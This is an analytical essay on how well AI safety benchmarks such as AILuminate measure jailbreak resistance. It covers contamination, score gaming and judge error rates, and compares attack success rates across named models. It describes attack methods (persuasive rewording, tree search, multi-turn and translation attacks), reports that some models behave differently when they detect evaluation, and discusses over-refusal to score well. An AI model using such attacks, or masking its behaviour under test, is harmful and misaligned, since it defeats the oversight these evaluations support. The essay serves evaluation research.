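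Each harmful request must be paired with a harmless one on the same topic so that differences in subject matter don't affect the results. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs prompts about the same event or institution that ask for different things, such as a factual explanation in one and persuasion in the other. It also puts dangerous-sounding words in harmless contexts, such as "morphine" in an academic chemistry question.

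Both studies changed more than vocabulary, so the models may have been reacting partly to an unfamiliar form of request. Another control would keep the alarming words but make the other changes. The single-word substitutions by Zhang and colleagues had much smaller effects than the complete rewrites by Golchin and Wetter, which raised the attack success rate by 69 to 85 points. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and measures, but it is a reason to test vocabulary and form separately.

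People would also need to compare a sample of the original and reworded requests before seeing any answers, and record how often they agreed that the goal was the same. Preparing the harmless half of the test would take little extra work, because the program that rewords the harmful requests can also reword the harmless ones.

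## What happens to a score once the taxonomy and prompts are public?

Publishing a benchmark makes its prompts more likely to end up in a model's training data by accident, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web. Researchers call this contamination, and a contaminated model may refuse a prompt only because the prompt was in its training data. Developers can also write new prompts for the published categories and train on those, which lowers the violation rate on similar unpublished prompts. Attackers can read the taxonomy to find out which harms it leaves out. This moves their distribution Q towards inputs that developers had less reason to test, though it doesn't change how the model answers any input.

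A better score can also mean that the model has become safer. Comparing violation rates on several sets of prompts before and after the improvement helps to distinguish between the explanations.

| What happened | Published prompts | Unpublished prompts from the same pool | New prompts by other writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts leaked into training | Rate falls | Little change | Little change |
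| The developer trained on similar prompts | Rate falls | Rate falls | Rate falls less, or not at all |
| The model became safer in general | Rate falls | Rate falls | Rate falls |
| Attackers studied the taxonomy | No change | No change | No change |

The comparison is fair only if the sets are equally difficult. The benchmark's developers can also check for leaks more directly by putting a unique marker, called a canary, in their files. A model that can reproduce the marker has probably trained on those files. To find out whether attackers use the taxonomy, researchers would need records of real attacks from before and after it was published.

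### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Suppose 20% of the harmful requests a product receives resemble the benchmark distribution D. The developer of model A tunes it to D, but the developer of model B does not.

| Model | Violation rate on D | Rate on other harmful requests | Rate on all harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
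| A before tuning | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| A after tuning | 0.5% | 30% | 24.1% |
| B | 2% | 10% | 8.4% |

On 12,000 prompts, A's violating responses fall from 600 to 60. Its rate of violating responses across all harmful requests falls by less than one percentage point, and an attacker who avoids requests like those in D succeeds as often as before. Before the tuning, the benchmark correctly ranked B as safer. Afterwards it ranks A as safer, although A is nearly three times as likely as B to give a violating response to a harmful request.

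AILuminate's relative grades would not correct this. With a reference score of 5%, A would rise from "Good" to "Very Good". If the developers of the reference models then tuned them the same way, the reference score would drop to 0.5%, A would return to "Good", and B would fall to "Poor".

The example assumes that tuning has no effect outside D, but in practice some of the effect may carry over. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes R2D2, a 2024 model trained against an attack designed to make a model begin its answer with a fixed phrase supplied by the benchmark. R2D2 also resisted other attacks aimed at that phrase relatively well, but it remained vulnerable to an attack in which a language model rewrites the request.

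### Llama Guard and the MLCommons hazard list

Meta's Llama Guard models are filters that label a request or an answer safe or unsafe. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on 13 hazard categories from an early MLCommons taxonomy. Twelve have the same names as AILuminate v1.0's twelve categories, and AILuminate covers the other, elections, under specialised advice. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) reports tests of an image-reading version on Meta's internal test set for the same taxonomy. According to NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4, Meta also based that model's training labels on the MLCommons list and added a category for misuse of code tools.

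The filter's training labels and the benchmark's categories therefore come from the same taxonomy. MLCommons' *Technical Users* also gives Llama Guard as an example of an open judge for AILuminate's demo test. A developer who used the same version of Llama Guard to filter answers and to judge them could get a perfect score, because the filter would block every answer the judge would mark unsafe. But MLCommons doesn't allow developers to publish demo results, and it uses its confidential judge for the official test.

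A filter can share a benchmark's categories without having been trained on its prompts, so the overlap is not contamination. MLCommons also wanted the taxonomy to be widely adopted. But a filter trained on those categories has been trained less on harms outside them, such as bias, so a good AILuminate score for a system with such a filter is weak evidence about those harms.

The first Llama Guard did much better on its own categories than on outside collections of prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, *Llama Guard* (2023) reports 0.945 for prompts from its own test set, 0.847 for a collection from OpenAI and 0.626 for ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The filter still did better on ToxicChat than every other method in the comparison. Unfamiliar categories may explain only part of the drop, because the outside collections define harm differently and the measure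 also depends on how common harmful prompts are in a collection.

### AILuminate's countermeasures

Besides hiding the official prompts, MLCommons doesn't let developers run the official test on demand, because they could then try many versions of a system and keep the one with the best score. Ghosh and colleagues also describe reserve prompts that MLCommons can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting, which occurs when a system has adapted to particular test items in a way that doesn't help with new ones.

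This check needs many prompts. Suppose a system has a violation rate of 1% on the old prompts and 2% on new ones. With 1,000 reserve prompts, MLCommons would expect about 20 violating responses instead of 10, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With 100, it would expect two instead of one, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

Keeping the judge confidential is also meant to stop developers from using its verdicts as training data. Developers still get some access to its verdicts, because the online practice test also uses a private judge. MLCommons describes that test as "a very close approximation to the official test". If developers could run it many times, they could tune a system to both the prompts and the judge.

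MLCommons also forbids developers to analyse the taxonomy's topics and tune a system to refuse questions about them. A system that refused every question about nerve gas, including a history student's, would score well on such prompts without recognising harm any better. Ghosh and colleagues list public corrections, restrictions on using the trademark and a permanent ban as possible penalties, and mention technical measures and periodic declarations by developers as ways to check compliance. Enforcement is difficult because ordinary safety training also teaches models to refuse requests in these categories, and v1.0 has no harmless prompts to expose a blanket refusal.

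In a checklist at the end of their paper, Ghosh and colleagues record that v1.0 has no canary and that MLCommons doesn't search the internet for leaked official prompts. They also record a licence that prohibits training on the sample prompts. However, the 1,200 demo prompts have a Creative Commons licence that permits any use with attribution. MLCommons only discourages training on them, and it offers them as examples for people building their own training sets. PyRIT, a Microsoft tool for testing AI systems, includes code to load these prompts, with a description that calls the practice set a "training dataset".

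The company under test may still see official prompts that are hidden from the public, because a hosted model has to receive every prompt to answer it. MLCommons explains in *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) that it sends the prompts through channels agreed with the providers, whose abuse detection would otherwise react to thousands of harmful requests. A provider that kept this traffic would have a copy of the hidden prompts. Some models can also tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes, so a good result may not carry over to real use even if no prompt has leaked.

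### What a hidden set from the same pool can detect

MLCommons divided its prompts between the practice set P and the official set O at random, so a system's violation rates on the two should differ only by chance, unless the system has seen one of them. If it has memorised the practice prompts and learned nothing more general,

mean of V over P < mean of V over O ≈ E[V(x)], with x drawn from D.

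A clear gap between the two sets is therefore good evidence of memorisation.

Now suppose that the system has learned the habits of the three suppliers, such as their favourite phrases or the pretexts they invented for the "knowledgeable" user. These are about equally common in both sets, so

mean of V over P ≈ mean of V over O ≈ E[V(x)], with x drawn from D,

and all three are lower than before. No gap appears, however many prompts MLCommons keeps hidden. The official set still gives a correct estimate of the violation rate on D, but D is the distribution to which the developer has fitted the system. Reserve prompts have the same limitation if the same suppliers wrote them to the same instructions.

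Variants of one seed could weaken even the check for memorisation. If a supplier wrote ten variants of a seed and MLCommons assigned each to the practice or official set by coin toss, any variant in the official set would have a 99.8% chance of having at least one of the other nine in the practice set. A system that had memorised the practice variant might then refuse the hidden official one too.

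Prompts by new writers would make a better test. MLCommons plans to have staff, volunteers, members of the public and hired specialists write prompts alongside its contracted suppliers. It will also retire prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish well between systems. MLCommons expects AILuminate to degrade over time, although the benchmark scored 75 out of 100 for longevity in BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks. The median score across 26 benchmarks was 5. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but AILuminate's paper includes answers to a pre-release version of BenchRisk's questions, so AILuminate's developers knew many of the criteria early.

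A system fitted to the original suppliers' habits should do worse on the new writers' prompts, but it would also do worse if those prompts were harder.

### Familiar prompts or easier ones?

This ambiguity affects the best-known comparison of safety filters on public and new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available filters on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 written for the study. Detection rates were 54–91% for the public prompts and 3–50% for the new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

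The ranges mix different kinds of results. The 3% matches the average result for requests framed as business matters, while the individual filters in Young's comparison classified between 24% and 51% of the new prompts correctly. A more serious problem is that about 500 of the public prompts are harmless conversations, which a filter should allow, compared with ten of the new prompts. A filter that allowed everything would therefore score about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones.

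The published accuracies are enough to estimate how many harmful prompts each filter caught. Each estimate is a range because it depends on how many of the ten harmless new prompts the filter allowed.

| Filter | Reported accuracy, public → new | Harmful public prompts detected (estimate) | Harmful new prompts detected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
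| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported drop of 26 points nearly disappears when only the harmful prompts are counted. The three most accurate filters, however, detected far fewer of the new harmful prompts, and the differences are much too large to be due to chance. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young credits with the best generalisation, caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either group.

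Exposure could explain the large drops, because the filters' developers may have trained on the public collections or on similar prompts. Difficulty could also explain them, because many of the public prompts state a harmful aim openly, whereas the new ones often resemble ordinary business or research questions. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may be biased towards styles expected to succeed. Some of them may not deserve a refusal. For example, one is a general question about what protects against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information), and a filter may well be right to allow it.

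The public prompts also varied widely in difficulty. Across the ten filters, the error rate ranged from 9% to 28% for the categories of JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark, but was 57% for a collection of jailbreaks that people used in 2022 and 2023. The filters' developers could have seen either collection, so much of the difference probably comes from the prompts. Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination and names a change in the kind of prompt as another possible cause.

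In a cleaner experiment, the same people would write all the prompts, following the same instructions, and then publish a random half. If systems released later did better on the published half, exposure would be the likely reason. To measure difficulty separately, the researchers could reword some of the published prompts in the style of the harder ones. MLCommons already has comparable practice and official sets, but it doesn't allow developers to publish practice results, so outsiders can't see whether scores on the two sets have diverged.

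### The case for publishing

More secrecy would help most benchmarks last. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which presents BenchRisk, concludes that every benchmark it scored low on longevity would improve substantially with more confidential practices. It also acknowledges that confidentiality conflicts with another standard for good benchmarks, that evaluation data should be accessible.

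Public prompts let other researchers repeat a test and compare their own systems on it. Beyer and colleagues note that even leading AI companies with large internal test sets rely on public ones for comparison with academic work. They also calculated that key results in the 2024 paper on deliberative alignment would have been statistically inconclusive on public prompts alone. Unless someone publishes larger sets of prompts, readers have to trust such results without being able to repeat the tests.

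Publishing prompts also lets outsiders find mistakes in them. Golchin and Wetter could count AdvBench's near-duplicates because the collection is public. Beyer and colleagues found that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places, so developers may reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse to answer. Outsiders can use AILuminate's practice prompts to scrutinize the official ones in a similar way, because both come from the same pool.

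The reasons for publishing a taxonomy are even stronger, because people who define harm differently can't easily compare results. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes small filters trained with Llama Guard 3 as their teacher and scored on categories aligned with AILuminate's. These filters couldn't be compared directly on those categories with several others that use different taxonomies. A public taxonomy also shows buyers what a grade leaves out, such as the accuracy of medical advice. Attackers can read it too, but hiding it would give little protection because they could find many of the gaps by trying requests on the model.

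MLCommons favours open methods with private prompts. According to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026), a network of government AI institutes that includes the UK, the US and the EU has agreed on principles of reproducibility and transparency but is still discussing what information to share. MLCommons could compromise by publishing official prompts after retiring them, so that outsiders could check old grades while the current prompts stayed hidden. Developers would learn more about the suppliers' habits from the retired prompts, so other suppliers would need to write the replacements.

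## Does a better benchmark score predict better resistance to attack?

A benchmark could understate every model's weakness to attack and still rank the models correctly, which might be enough for someone choosing between two models. The ranking is correct if the models with lower violation rates on the benchmark are also harder for attackers to break. Researchers can check this by running both the benchmark and attacks on the same models.

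### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. Each of n models gets a position in both, from safest to least safe, and d is the difference between a model's two positions. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If two adjacent models in a ranking of four swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Because ρ depends only on rank order, it stays at 1 even if attacks multiply every model's failure rate by ten.

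Models with violation rates near zero are hard to rank. If two models with true violation rates of 0.1% and 0.2% each answered the 1,000 prompts for one AILuminate hazard, they would average one and two violating responses. The safer model would score better about 61% of the time, the two would tie 21% of the time, and the less safe model would score better 18% of the time. Using all 12,000 official prompts would cut the chance that the safer model fails to score better to about 3%, provided the judge treats both models alike. If the judge wrongly flagged an extra 0.2% of the safer model's answers, perhaps because of their style, the expected order would reverse, and adding prompts would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

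Chance differences also weaken the correlation between two tests. Let R₁ and R₂ be the shares of the variance in each test's scores that come from real differences between models. For ordinary correlations, which use the scores themselves,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂).

If half the variance in benchmark scores is noise and the attack test has none, a perfect underlying relationship would produce a measured correlation of only 0.71. A weak correlation may therefore mean only that the benchmark can't reliably tell the models apart.

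### The same hazards under known attacks

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, presented version 0.5 of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark. It sends a model 1,200 public AILuminate prompts covering all twelve hazards, rewrites them with publicly known attacks, and sends the rewritten versions too. One judge assesses both sets of answers. The resilience gap is

safe rate on the ordinary prompts − safe rate under attack,

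where the safe rate is 100% minus the violation rate.

Across 39 open-weight models, the average safe rate fell from 79.89% on ordinary prompts to 60.07% under attack, a gap of about 20 percentage points. The violation rate roughly doubled. The gap was largest for hate, at 25.7 points, and smallest for sexual content, at 6.4 points, where models had done worst on ordinary prompts. MLCommons reports that all 39 models did worse under attack. In a smaller test of five models that also accept images, the average gap was 25 points, although one of the five did better under attack.

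Attacks can lower every model's score without changing the ranking if all the scores fall by similar amounts. Goel and colleagues did not publish a rank correlation, and they kept the models anonymous, but their grades give some indication of how evenly the models fell. Thirty-five of the 39 models got a lower grade under attack. Of the three that started at "Very Good", two fell to "Good" and one to "Fair". Five models fell from "Good" to "Poor", while the others that started at "Good" fell by one grade at most. So models that started with the same grade could end up at least one grade apart, though some of them may already have had quite different scores within that grade.

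The judge makes the size of the gap uncertain. On a test set of attacked prompts, it missed 17.1% of violating answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. If these error rates held for all 39 models and v is the true violation rate,

reported violation rate = 0.297 + 0.532v.

At these error rates, the reported average of 39.9% under attack would correspond to a true rate of only about 19%. The same rates can't apply to ordinary prompts, because even a perfectly safe model would score 29.7%, and the average was 20.1%. The judge probably flags safe responses by mistake more often when prompts contain attacks, which would explain part of the gap between the two averages. Its errors also shrink the differences between models, so a true difference of 10 points would show up as about 5. MLCommons itself considers these error rates too high for important decisions.

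### Why known attacks give only a lower limit

If T₁ to Tₖ are the known ways of rewriting a prompt x, then

mean of V(Tᵢ(x)) ≤ largest V(Tᵢ(x)) ≤ max V over A,

as long as the attacker's set of inputs A includes the rewritten prompts. The benchmark estimates the mean on the left, because it gives every attack equal weight. A real attacker can choose whichever attack works best on the model, or invent a new one. Apart from the judge's errors, a score under known attacks is therefore a lower limit on the worst case.

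Equal weighting can also produce a misleading ranking. Suppose two attacks succeed on model A 10% and 60% of the time, and both succeed on model B 40% of the time. Model A has the lower average, 35% against 40%, but an attacker who knows which attack to use succeeds more often on A. Goel and colleagues found that individual attacks affected models very differently. All but one of the attacks lowered at least one model's safe rate by more than 30 points, and all but one made at least one other model safer. They conclude that the results depend critically on which attacks the benchmark includes.

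MLCommons later tried to make that choice more systematic. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) warn that well-publicised attacks dominate many collections, so a model fitted to those attacks can look more robust than it is. They classify attacks by mechanism so that testers can sample evenly from the different kinds. MLCommons (2026) states that this version, 0.7, is "not a Benchmark release", so it has no new scores. The gap was only 7.6 points in the later v1.0 draft, but that draft used a different selection of systems, prompts and attacks, so the smaller gap isn't evidence of progress.

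### Single prompts and conversations

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI against single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In the single-turn test, each model received the same 2,006 prompts, which already used attack techniques such as impersonation and paraphrase. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks, or about 466 per model, in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers over several turns. Conley and Chang both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if companies conclude that models need more protection.

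The table shows the share of single prompts and of multi-turn attacks that succeeded (the attack success rate, or ASR). It includes the nine models whose two rates Conley and Chang discuss individually.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
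| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

For these nine models, ρ is 0.40. The model with the lower single-turn rate also has the lower multi-turn rate in 23 of the 36 possible pairs, compared with an average of 18 if the choices were random. The estimate of ρ is very uncertain. If the nine were a random sample of models, the true ρ could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.85. Including the other six models would probably raise ρ, since four of them are Claude models that did well on both tests.

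Much of the disagreement comes from Amazon's Nova models. Without them, ρ for the remaining six is 0.89. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, yet about a third of the single prompts succeeded against it. An attacker in a conversation can open with any of those prompts, so with the same goals and enough attempts, being able to continue the conversation can't make the attacker less successful. The lower multi-turn rates must come from something else, such as different goals or an automated attacker that didn't use the most effective single prompts, so they don't show that Nova 2 Lite has the best worst-case safety of the 15.

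At the other end of the single-turn ranking, two models with similarly low failure rates differed substantially under multi-turn attack. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 44 of the 2,006 single-turn prompts and GPT-5.4 on about 55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the multi-turn test, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, even though the attacks come from only about 97 conversations per model and are not all independent.

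Conley and Chang don't report that the two tests had the same goals, and the categories they list suggest they didn't. The single-turn prompts had the most success with hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder, forest exploitation and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Gemini 3 Pro's increase from 18% to 73% therefore can't be attributed to the conversation alone. The judging may have differed too. Conley and Chang used success labels from Cisco's existing records without rechecking them, and they don't say how much of the labelling people did.

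These problems weaken the claim that single-turn tests misrank models, but they don't help a buyer relying on a single-turn score. Published benchmarks also differ from real attacks in their goals and in how success is judged, and a ranking that holds only when everything else is equal has limited practical use. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang argues that real attackers persist after a refusal, so single-turn scores don't reflect how they attack. The Nova results count against this, because single prompts were more successful than multi-turn attacks on all three models.

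### Two generations of Claude models and a point release

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful goals. The static attacks disguised each goal with six fixed techniques, such as encoding the request. In the persuasion attack, another model rewrote the request once, without seeing any reply from the target. In the tree search, the attacking model tried several rewordings, kept the promising ones and revised them based on the target's replies. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judging models, all from different companies, rated the answer harmful.

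Each attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeeded. For each goal, a persuasion attempt or a complete tree search counts as one attempt, and each static disguise counts as its own attempt.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
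| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any reply (both attacks) | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

A fourth attack, which repeatedly revised a single prompt, covered only part of the goals and left out Fable 5.1, so it can't support a full comparison.

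Static disguises greatly underestimated the risk. The tree search succeeded about 50 times as often against Opus 4.8 and nearly 140 times as often against Fable 5. Both methods still ranked the two models in the same order. The static success rates were close to zero, but almost 47,000 attempts per model made them precise enough to tell the models apart. With only two models, the rankings would agree half the time by chance, so this is weak evidence that static tests rank models correctly in general.

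The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worse than its predecessor, Fable 5, on the combined attacks. Persuasion accounted for most of the increase in successful attacks, with 597 successes against Fable 5.1 compared with 33 against Fable 5. Franco did not try the static disguises on Fable 5.1, so the study can't show whether a static score would have given any warning.

It is also uncertain whether the model itself became less robust, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, with a newer attacking model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates by similar amounts across attacks and goals, whereas the increase was far larger for persuasion, and success on child-safety goals under tree search nearly halved. Franco also claims that the difference under tree search disappears among attempts with a reply, but the rates in the paper's table are 9.74%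 and 12.07%. A newer attacker might still be especially good at persuasion, because that attack depends on a single rewrite, whereas a search gives a weaker writer several chances. Franco accepts that the size of the increase is uncertain and that testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question.

The ranking also depends on how many of the five judges must call an answer harmful for it to count. Fable 5 was the safest model whether Franco required one judge or all five. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree, but slightly better when one or two were enough.

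An overall ranking also hides differences between hazards. Opus 4.8 failed on 9.24% of attempts with cybersecurity goals, while the two Fable models failed on about 1% or less. Fable 5.1 was the weakest on criminal and economic goals, failing on 13.52% of attempts. A company worried mainly about cyberattacks would therefore rank Fable 5.1 above Opus 4.8, the reverse of their overall order.

### Refusing more often and resisting better

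The lower rows of the table separate two reasons for a low ASR:

ASR = share of attempts that draw a reply × success rate among those attempts.

Tree-search attacks succeeded 59% as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Nearly all of this difference arose because Fable 5 replied about 61% as often. When it did reply, attacks succeeded about 96% as often as they did against Opus 4.8. Persuasion attacks succeeded far less often against Fable 5, even when only attempts that got a reply are counted. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion, not tree search.

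This distinction helps to explain the results, but the unadjusted ASR is still the relevant figure for an attacker, who gains nothing when a model returns no text. "Reply" here means any text, including a written refusal, so the first factor isn't a complete refusal rate. The adjusted figures also cover different sets of attempts for different models. If one model returns nothing for the most dangerous requests, the requests it does reply to may be easier or harder to exploit than those another model replies to. The test had no harmless requests, so it can't show whether models return nothing to harmless users often enough to make them less useful.

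Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, did include harmless requests. They wrote 47 sets of three biology prompts, each set asking for the same kind of protein-design work on a low-risk, a borderline and a "dual-use" target, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful uses. Across 19 models, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To measure how well a model told the levels of risk apart, they used Youden's J:

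J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on low-risk prompts.

A model that refuses all prompts or none has J = 0. Each risk level makes up a third of the prompts, so a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no others has an overall refusal rate of only a third, even though its J is 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all prompts, so its J can't be higher than about 0.16.

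No attacker took part, so these results don't measure resistance to jailbreaks. They show that ranking models by refusal rate rewards them for refusing harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. J is also limited, because researchers can have good reasons to ask about the dual-use targets, so refusing isn't always right. Weidener and colleagues therefore added 15 explicitly harmful prompts that every model should have refused. Seven models refused every time, while three almost never refused.

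General ability may also affect scores. Conley and Chang draw on *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study of then-current models by Ren and colleagues. It found that results on many safety benchmarks, including tests with static attacks, rose with general ability and training compute. Resistance to adaptive attacks, which change during the test, was much less closely related to ability. If, for illustration, static scores had a correlation of 0.8 with ability, adaptive scores had a correlation of 0.2, and ability were the only thing linking the two scores, their correlation with each other would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A better static score would then mostly indicate a more capable model.

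A safety benchmark can still be valid if its scores rise with general ability, since a more capable model may recognise more harmful requests. But more capable models don't always resist attacks better. In Cisco's multi-turn test, attacks succeeded on GPT-5.4 about twice as often as on its smaller versions, Mini and Nano.

### Where rankings agree

In Cisco's study, single-turn and multi-turn results agree most clearly at the extremes. All five Claude models had single-turn attack success rates below 4% and multi-turn rates no higher than 16.2%, while Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did badly on both tests. Turning on its reasoning lowered the single-turn rate by 10 points and the multi-turn rate by 45. Comparing two settings of one model removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies. In this case, the single-turn test correctly showed which setting was safer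 but greatly understated the benefit.

Different attack tests also agree with each other to some extent. When Galisai and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in literary and scholarly styles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of three models, followed by GPT-5.4 and then Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Cisco's multi-turn test gave the same order, with rates of 13%, 25% and 73%, though it used Gemini 3 Pro instead of 3.1 Pro Preview. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI also resisted attacks better than those from Google and xAI. Two tests would rank three models in the same order by chance one time in six, but together with the FAR.AI results, the pattern suggests lasting differences in how much protection the companies build in.

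Galisai and colleagues tested models with fixed, single prompts, so a test doesn't necessarily have to be adaptive to rank models usefully. Their prompts used unfamiliar styles, which led to widely different results across models. A static test may therefore rank models better if developers haven't trained against its attacks, and it could lose that advantage once they do.

A proper test of rankings would use the same goals and judges for every model, both with and without attacks. It would also need many models, about 75 to estimate the rank correlation (ρ) to within 0.2 if its true value were 0.4. MLCommons already has results for 39 models on the same goals, with and without known attacks, and could publish the rank correlation without naming the models. This would show whether ordinary scores predict resistance to static attacks. Testing the same models with adaptive attacks, which adjust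 to a model's replies, could then show whether either ranking still holds.

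## How far can the automatic judges of responses be trusted?

A judge makes a false-safe error when it rates a violating response as acceptable, and a false-unsafe error when it flags an acceptable response as violating. Its sensitivity is the share of violating responses it flags, which equals 1 minus the false-safe rate.

Let v be the true violation rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-unsafe rate. Out of N responses, vN are violating, and the judge flags a share s of them. The other (1 − v)N are acceptable, and the judge flags a share f of those. Adding the flagged responses and dividing by N gives the measured rate:

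m = v × s + (1 − v) × f.

Suppose a system has a true violation rate of 0.1%, and the judge catches every violation but wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. Then

m = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1%.

On AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts, the judge would flag about 132 responses, of which only 12 would be real violations. About 91% of the flags would be errors, even though the judge classifies about 99% of all responses correctly. Halving the true violation rate would lower the measured rate only from 1.10% to 1.05%, a change too small to detect with 12,000 prompts.

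If the judge also misses violations, its errors can make the measured violation rate too high or too low. With a sensitivity (s) of 80% and the same false-unsafe rate (f) of 1%, a true violation rate of 0.1% would measure as 1.1%, but a true rate of 40% would measure as 33%. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is f / (f + 1 − s), which is about 5% for this judge. The judge makes systems below that rate look more dangerous than they are and systems above it look safer.

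### AILuminate's judge and its grades

Each model in AILuminate's ensemble estimates how likely a response is to be safe or unsafe. MLCommons adjusts the threshold for flagging a response using the entropy of these probabilities, which is highest when the two are equal. Moving the threshold to reduce missed violations increases false alarms, where safe responses are flagged as unsafe, and vice versa. Most tested systems have had safety training and rarely give violating responses, so Ghosh and colleagues accept more false alarms to avoid missing the few violations that occur. They describe the resulting false-alarm rate as high, so the scores probably overstate violations.

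They use the two error rates to calculate a band around each score, and this band can span several grades. They add that the reference system's score has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. But the bias doesn't cancel out, because false alarms increase both scores and so pull their ratio towards 1. The invented figures below assume that the judge catches every unsafe response and has a false-unsafe rate of 2% for every system.

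| System | True violation rate | True ratio and grade | Measured rate | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 1, Good | 3.96% | 1, Good |
| Safer system | 0.5% | 0.25, Very Good | 2.49% | 0.63, Good |
| Less safe system | 8% | 4, Poor | 9.84% | 2.48, Fair |

Judge errors move the safer system down one grade and the less safe system up one. Relative grading also works only if the judge makes similar errors on every system's responses.

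### Why attacked responses are harder to judge

MLCommons could train its judge for a known set of prompts, but attacks produce responses that may be missing from a judge's training data, such as garbled text, fiction or machine translation. Judges that only look for stock refusal phrases easily misclassify responses. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat detergent and instead warned parents about the danger. The warning contained no stock refusal phrase, so this method counted it as a successful jailbreak.

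*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges on eight attacks, using 50 AdvBench requests and three small open-weight models, two of them from 2023. One attack translated requests into less common languages. It made four translations of each request and counted as successful if at least one of them worked. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by phrase matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a Qwen3 model with detailed scoring instructions. The attack ranked first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. The paper had no human labels for the full set, so its results show how much the judges disagree but not each judge's error rate.

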